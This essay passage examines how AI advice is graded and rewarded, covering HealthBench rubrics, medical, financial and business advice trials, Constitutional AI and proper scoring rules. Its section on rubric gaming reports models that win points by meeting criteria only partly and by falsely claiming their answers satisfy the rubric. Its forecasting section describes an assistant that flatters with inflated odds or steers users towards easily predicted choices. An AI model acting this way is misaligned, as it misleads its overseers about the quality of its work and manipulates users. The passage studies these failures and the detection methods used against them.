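An answer that says only "go to A&E now" scores 10 / 20 = 0.5. An answer that meets the next three criteria but never mentions emergency care also scores 0.5, though a user who relied on it could die. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this weakness, in which points for easy criteria make up for missing a critical one. A developer can reduce it by awarding points for the lower-weighted criteria only to answers that also recommend emergency care. The second answer would then score 0.

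OpenAI also checked its grading model, GPT-4.1, against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the data from this check, in which 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 34 widely applicable criteria. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, which was between 55% and 75% of the time.

OpenAI reported that HealthBench scores rose quickly, from 32% for GPT-4o to 67% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. A harder successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, and *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that its scores are adjusted for length. Without the adjustment, longer answers would have an advantage because they have more chances to meet a criterion. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4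 beat physicians on this test even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) also turns the original HealthBench test into a reward, training models on 4,000 of its conversations and testing them on the other 1,000. A high score is weaker evidence after such training, because the model has practised on the same kind of rubric.

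### How models game a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong grading model. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria on which the small model had just started earning points. They counted a point as wrong only if three leading models all rejected it.

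During training, the share of wrong points on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for claims that the answer only implied, and for mentioning the right topic without making the right point.

A better grader therefore helps a lot, but it can't fix the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three leading models to compare answers from before and after training with the strong medical grader. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric show what had changed:

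| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% on avoiding faults or getting the facts right. Listing what a good answer mentions is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. A rubric for the career question might give points for mentioning savings, pensions, notice periods and health insurance, and a model could earn all of them with a long answer that gets the notice period wrong.

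Software generated these rubrics and other models judged the quality, so the size of the decline is uncertain. But the team found the same pattern on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and about 76% of the weight is on things to include.

Models can also earn points by claiming that their answers meet the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model made this claim more often as training went on, even when its answer lacked the explanation the rubric required. By step 600, all eight of its answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts. The group comparison described in the first section makes no adjustment when all scores are equal, so the model could learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts.

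One repair is to make the grader quote the passage that earns each point. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the list the model optimises for keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes fixing faulty rubrics before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study detection in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in a grader and looking for the point at which a model begins to exploit them.

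Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured using only the model being trained. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrank as the model learned what the rubric rewarded, and stopped shrinking at about the point where the leading models' scores peaked. The weak grader's own score kept rising, so it didn't show when to stop training.

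### Principles in place of checklists

A developer can't write a rubric for every question a user might ask. Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, uses one fixed set of principles for all questions. Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards back to this method. In its first stage, a model criticises its own answers against a principle and rewrites them, and developers train it on the rewrites. In the second stage, a model compares two answers and estimates how likely each is to fit a principle better. Developers train a preference model on these estimates, and the preference model supplies the reward.

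Suppose the principle is to prefer the answer that better serves the user's long-term interests. The grading model might give 80% to the answer that asks about savings and 20% to the one that says to resign and trust your instincts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, training then moves the two scores towards a gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 in favour of asking about savings. Users' own votes could easily have favoured the other answer. OpenAI has used a more direct version, called deliberative alignment, in which a grading model scores the answer against the relevant part of the company's safety rules.

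Anthropic and OpenAI both address the problems with engagement in their published principles. Anthropic tells Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because they benefit and not out of compulsion. It accepts reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection, a standard close to the ideal-adviser account of welfare. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a rule against flattery and another in favour of supporting users' ties to other people.

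Principles this broad can cover situations that no checklist anticipated, but the grader has to judge someone's long-term interests from the text alone. Well-intended principles also don't guarantee a useful reward. Anthropic's own preference model, for example, was no better than random picking at avoiding disempowering answers.

### Model advice against the best of Reddit

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 210 people to judge advice on self-discipline. In the first of two studies, 161 participants read posts from a Reddit forum and rated four anonymous replies to each. Two were popular Reddit comments, including the top-voted one, and the others came from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Participants rated both models' replies higher than either Reddit comment for effectiveness, clarity, support and fit to the person.

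The models' lead grew when participants ranked the replies by long-term benefit. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on almost everything except avoiding flattery, although GPT-5 was stronger on general benchmarks.

The paper calls these raters experts, but acknowledges that they "may not technically be". The team used a paid survey site to recruit teachers, human resources staff, therapists, personal trainers and people in similar jobs. The median rater took about 21 minutes to complete the whole task, which included reading and rating eight replies. The raters had more relevant experience than a random sample, but we can't tell from this study whether specialists in self-discipline would agree with them.

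The long-term ranking is also weaker evidence than its name suggests. Kumar and colleagues told raters to imagine that the person follows the advice consistently for months, which leaves out much of the difficulty of self-discipline. Nobody in the study followed any of the advice, and the researchers didn't assess its safety.

Length may have affected the ratings too. In the second study, 49 new raters compared edited versions of the replies. The top Reddit comments ranked first overall after a model edited them freely, which lengthened them from about 113 words to 317. They ranked last when the model followed suggestions from the first group of raters and kept them to about 120 words. Raters may have good reason to value thoroughness, but a developer who used such rankings as a reward should expect much longer answers.

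### When the user has to describe the symptoms

An expert usually grades a finished answer to a complete question. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people have to ask the question themselves. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be relevant and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

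| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing care, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts show two reasons users missed the right answer. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information. Second, users did not pick up many of the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them right, and users were hardly better than chance at choosing among them.

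Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

A developer who based the reward on expert grading of complete scenarios would have found the models almost perfect at naming conditions, with about 5 points left to gain. The users' results could have improved by more than 60 points, nearly all of it through better exchange of information between the model and the user. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) similarly criticizes medical benchmarks for starting from a ready-made case and skipping the interview in which a doctor finds out what the problem is.

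When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, the model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its results across scenarios were unrelated to those of real participants on this task. This is a reason for caution about methods that train an assistant on simulated users, including hindsight simulation.

### Does better diagnosis close the gap?

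AI diagnosis has improved a great deal since the 2024 models used in that trial. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency department cases. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system also chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. According to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases, while physicians got 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On emergency cases, the system got 80% and physicians got 47%.

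The physicians in this comparison were generalists, whereas a hospital would normally refer such cases to specialists. The system also put its questions to a simulation built from case records, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that this did not establish patient outcomes. A frightened person at home may not answer a well-chosen question as clearly as a case record does.

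Someone with medical training can get far more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those who used a language model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew which details to include and how to judge the reply. An assistant that interviewed its users well might therefore help the public much more than the models in Bean and colleagues' trial did, but nobody can infer this from its diagnostic score.

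### Better treatment plans and similar recoveries

A trial in Kenya measured both expert opinion and results. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave about half of 103 clinical officers an AI tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinical officers are trained practitioners who provide much of the country's primary care. The officers treated 9,691 patients during the trial.

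Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits judged the AI-assisted care better. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times higher with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Patient satisfaction was the same in both groups.

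The experts may still have been right about the plans. Most patients in primary care get better anyway, so even a much better plan may prevent few failures. The adjusted estimate was about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By the earlier sample-size rule of thumb, detecting that difference would take 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 12,500 patients per group, and this trial had about 4,700. For rarer events such as hospital admission, Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 100,000 patients.

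Low adherence probably weakened the effect too. In 1,000 cases where the tool had raised a serious warning, reviewers judged about 92% of its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. A reward based only on the quality of the advice would not reflect whether clinicians followed it.

### Financial advice over a simulated lifetime

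The results of financial advice can take 40 years to appear, so Taha Choukhmane of MIT and three colleagues simulated the lives of people who follow it. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes their method. They asked 1,000 people to write requests for advice on saving, spending and investing, then created virtual people who earn, lose jobs, invest and pay taxes from their early twenties to about 90. At each stage, ChatGPT 5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash answered a request written by someone in a similar situation, and the virtual person followed the advice.

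The advice was mostly sound by the standards of economic theory. It led the virtual people to save during their working lives, hold diversified stock funds and reduce risk after about 45. Many of them retired with more than $1 million. By comparison, *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that around 40% of the people who wrote the requests had less than $10,000 in savings. Much of that difference must come from age and from the virtual people following every recommendation for decades.

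The quality of the advice depended on how people asked. Requests from people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at age 60 (about 4%) than those from people with high literacy. Requests from people who had never asked AI for financial advice led to nearly $100,000 less (about 6%) than those from people who had. Women's requests led to nearly $60,000 less than men's. About a third of the gender gap came from the model itself, which recommended fewer stocks when the same request was labeled as coming from a woman.

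More wealth isn't always better for the person, though. Part of the gender gap reflects lower investment risk, which some women may have wanted. Vereckey also reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the models told people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending too sharply, even when they had savings. Such cuts would leave someone richer at 60 but worse off by the economists' own standard of steady spending. If a developer used this simulation as a reward, wealth at 60 would therefore be a poor choice of what to maximise.

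The simulation could also miss a conflict of interest. Vanguard products appeared in 6% of responses, although fewer than 0.4% of requests mentioned the company. Its funds may well be suitable, but Tim de Silva, one of the researchers, warns that AI companies could have an incentive to steer users towards particular products.

### Business advice that helped some and hurt others

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues ran a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. One group could ask a mentor based on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp, and the other got a standard business guide. They then measured the businesses' revenue and profit.

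On average, the mentor made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained roughly 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost roughly 8% to 10%. Both groups used the mentor. As exploratory explanations, the researchers suggest that struggling owners brought harder problems and that successful owners were better at picking out the useful advice.

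A developer who rewarded the average result would have concluded that the mentor was worthless and might have replaced it with something that helped the successful owners less. Estimating the value of advice separately for each kind of user would be better, since the two groups may need different help. This takes more data, and the developer has to know in advance which differences between users matter.

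### Scoring the forecasts inside advice

Advice often contains a forecast, such as the chance that a new business will survive for two years. Developers can reward accurate forecasts with a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if the forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting its actual probability estimate.

One proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

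penalty = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the assistant estimates that the business has a 40% chance of surviving. If it says 40%, its expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. If it says 70% to please the user, the expected penalty rises to 0.33. Stating p when the true belief is q adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty, so the assistant minimizes its expected penalty by stating what it believes.

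Many reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, the average penalty would be 0.48 for saying 40% and only 0.40 for saying 0%, so the assistant would learn to state every forecast as a certainty. The logarithmic penalty used to train reward models is also proper.

But a proper rule rewards only the forecast, and a good forecaster can still give bad advice. The forecast about the business can be scored only if the user starts the business. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the user would keep their present job for two years. That forecast has an expected penalty of 0.05, compared with 0.24 for the business. An assistant trained to minimise its average penalty could learn to talk people into whatever is easiest to predict. Developers can avoid this by scoring the forecast and the recommendation separately, or by asking for forecasts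 about people whose decisions the assistant can't influence.

### Disagreement, personal aims and slow trials

When experts disagree about what a good answer is, the case for replacing the user's verdict with theirs is weaker. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. Differences in the physicians' general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case, so choosing physicians more carefully or writing clearer criteria would not remove most of the variation.

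Physicians mostly disagree over borderline answers, so a reward based on their marks can still separate clearly good advice from clearly bad advice. Averaging the marks of several physicians also reduces the effect of disagreement. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving graders more context should therefore help, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

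An automated grader may match experts more closely when it answers smaller questions. *RubricsTree* (2026) broke the assessment of personal health advice into simple yes-or-no criteria, which raised agreement between the automated scores and six experts' scores from 0.29 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right, since a whole profession can share a mistake.

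A harder problem is that a rubric may leave out what the user wants. This hardly matters for the severe headache, because nearly everyone with bleeding around the brain wants to survive. For the career question, the expert writing the rubric has to guess how much this user values security, and that guess affects the advice to everyone who asks something similar. A partial solution is to give points for asking about the user's aims, or to add criteria based on aims the user has stated. HealthBench includes criteria on seeking context, but physicians disagreed about these more than any others, in 30% of cases. They seem to find it hard to say when an assistant should ask another question and when it should answer.

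Trials avoid both problems if they measure something the participants care about, but their results can arrive late. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time much stronger models had replaced the ones they tested. The experiment itself caused little of the delay. Data collection took under eight weeks, and paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost less than £3,000, so a company could repeat a trial like that before every major release.

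It couldn't do the same with a trial of advice on careers or retirement savings. For those subjects, developers could run occasional long trials to find out which quick measures predict the results, and train on those measures between trials. The Kenyan clinic trial was large for the field but still couldn't settle whether better-rated treatment plans lead to fewer treatment failures. Even a well-tested measure could stop predicting results once developers train on it, so they would have to keep running new trials.
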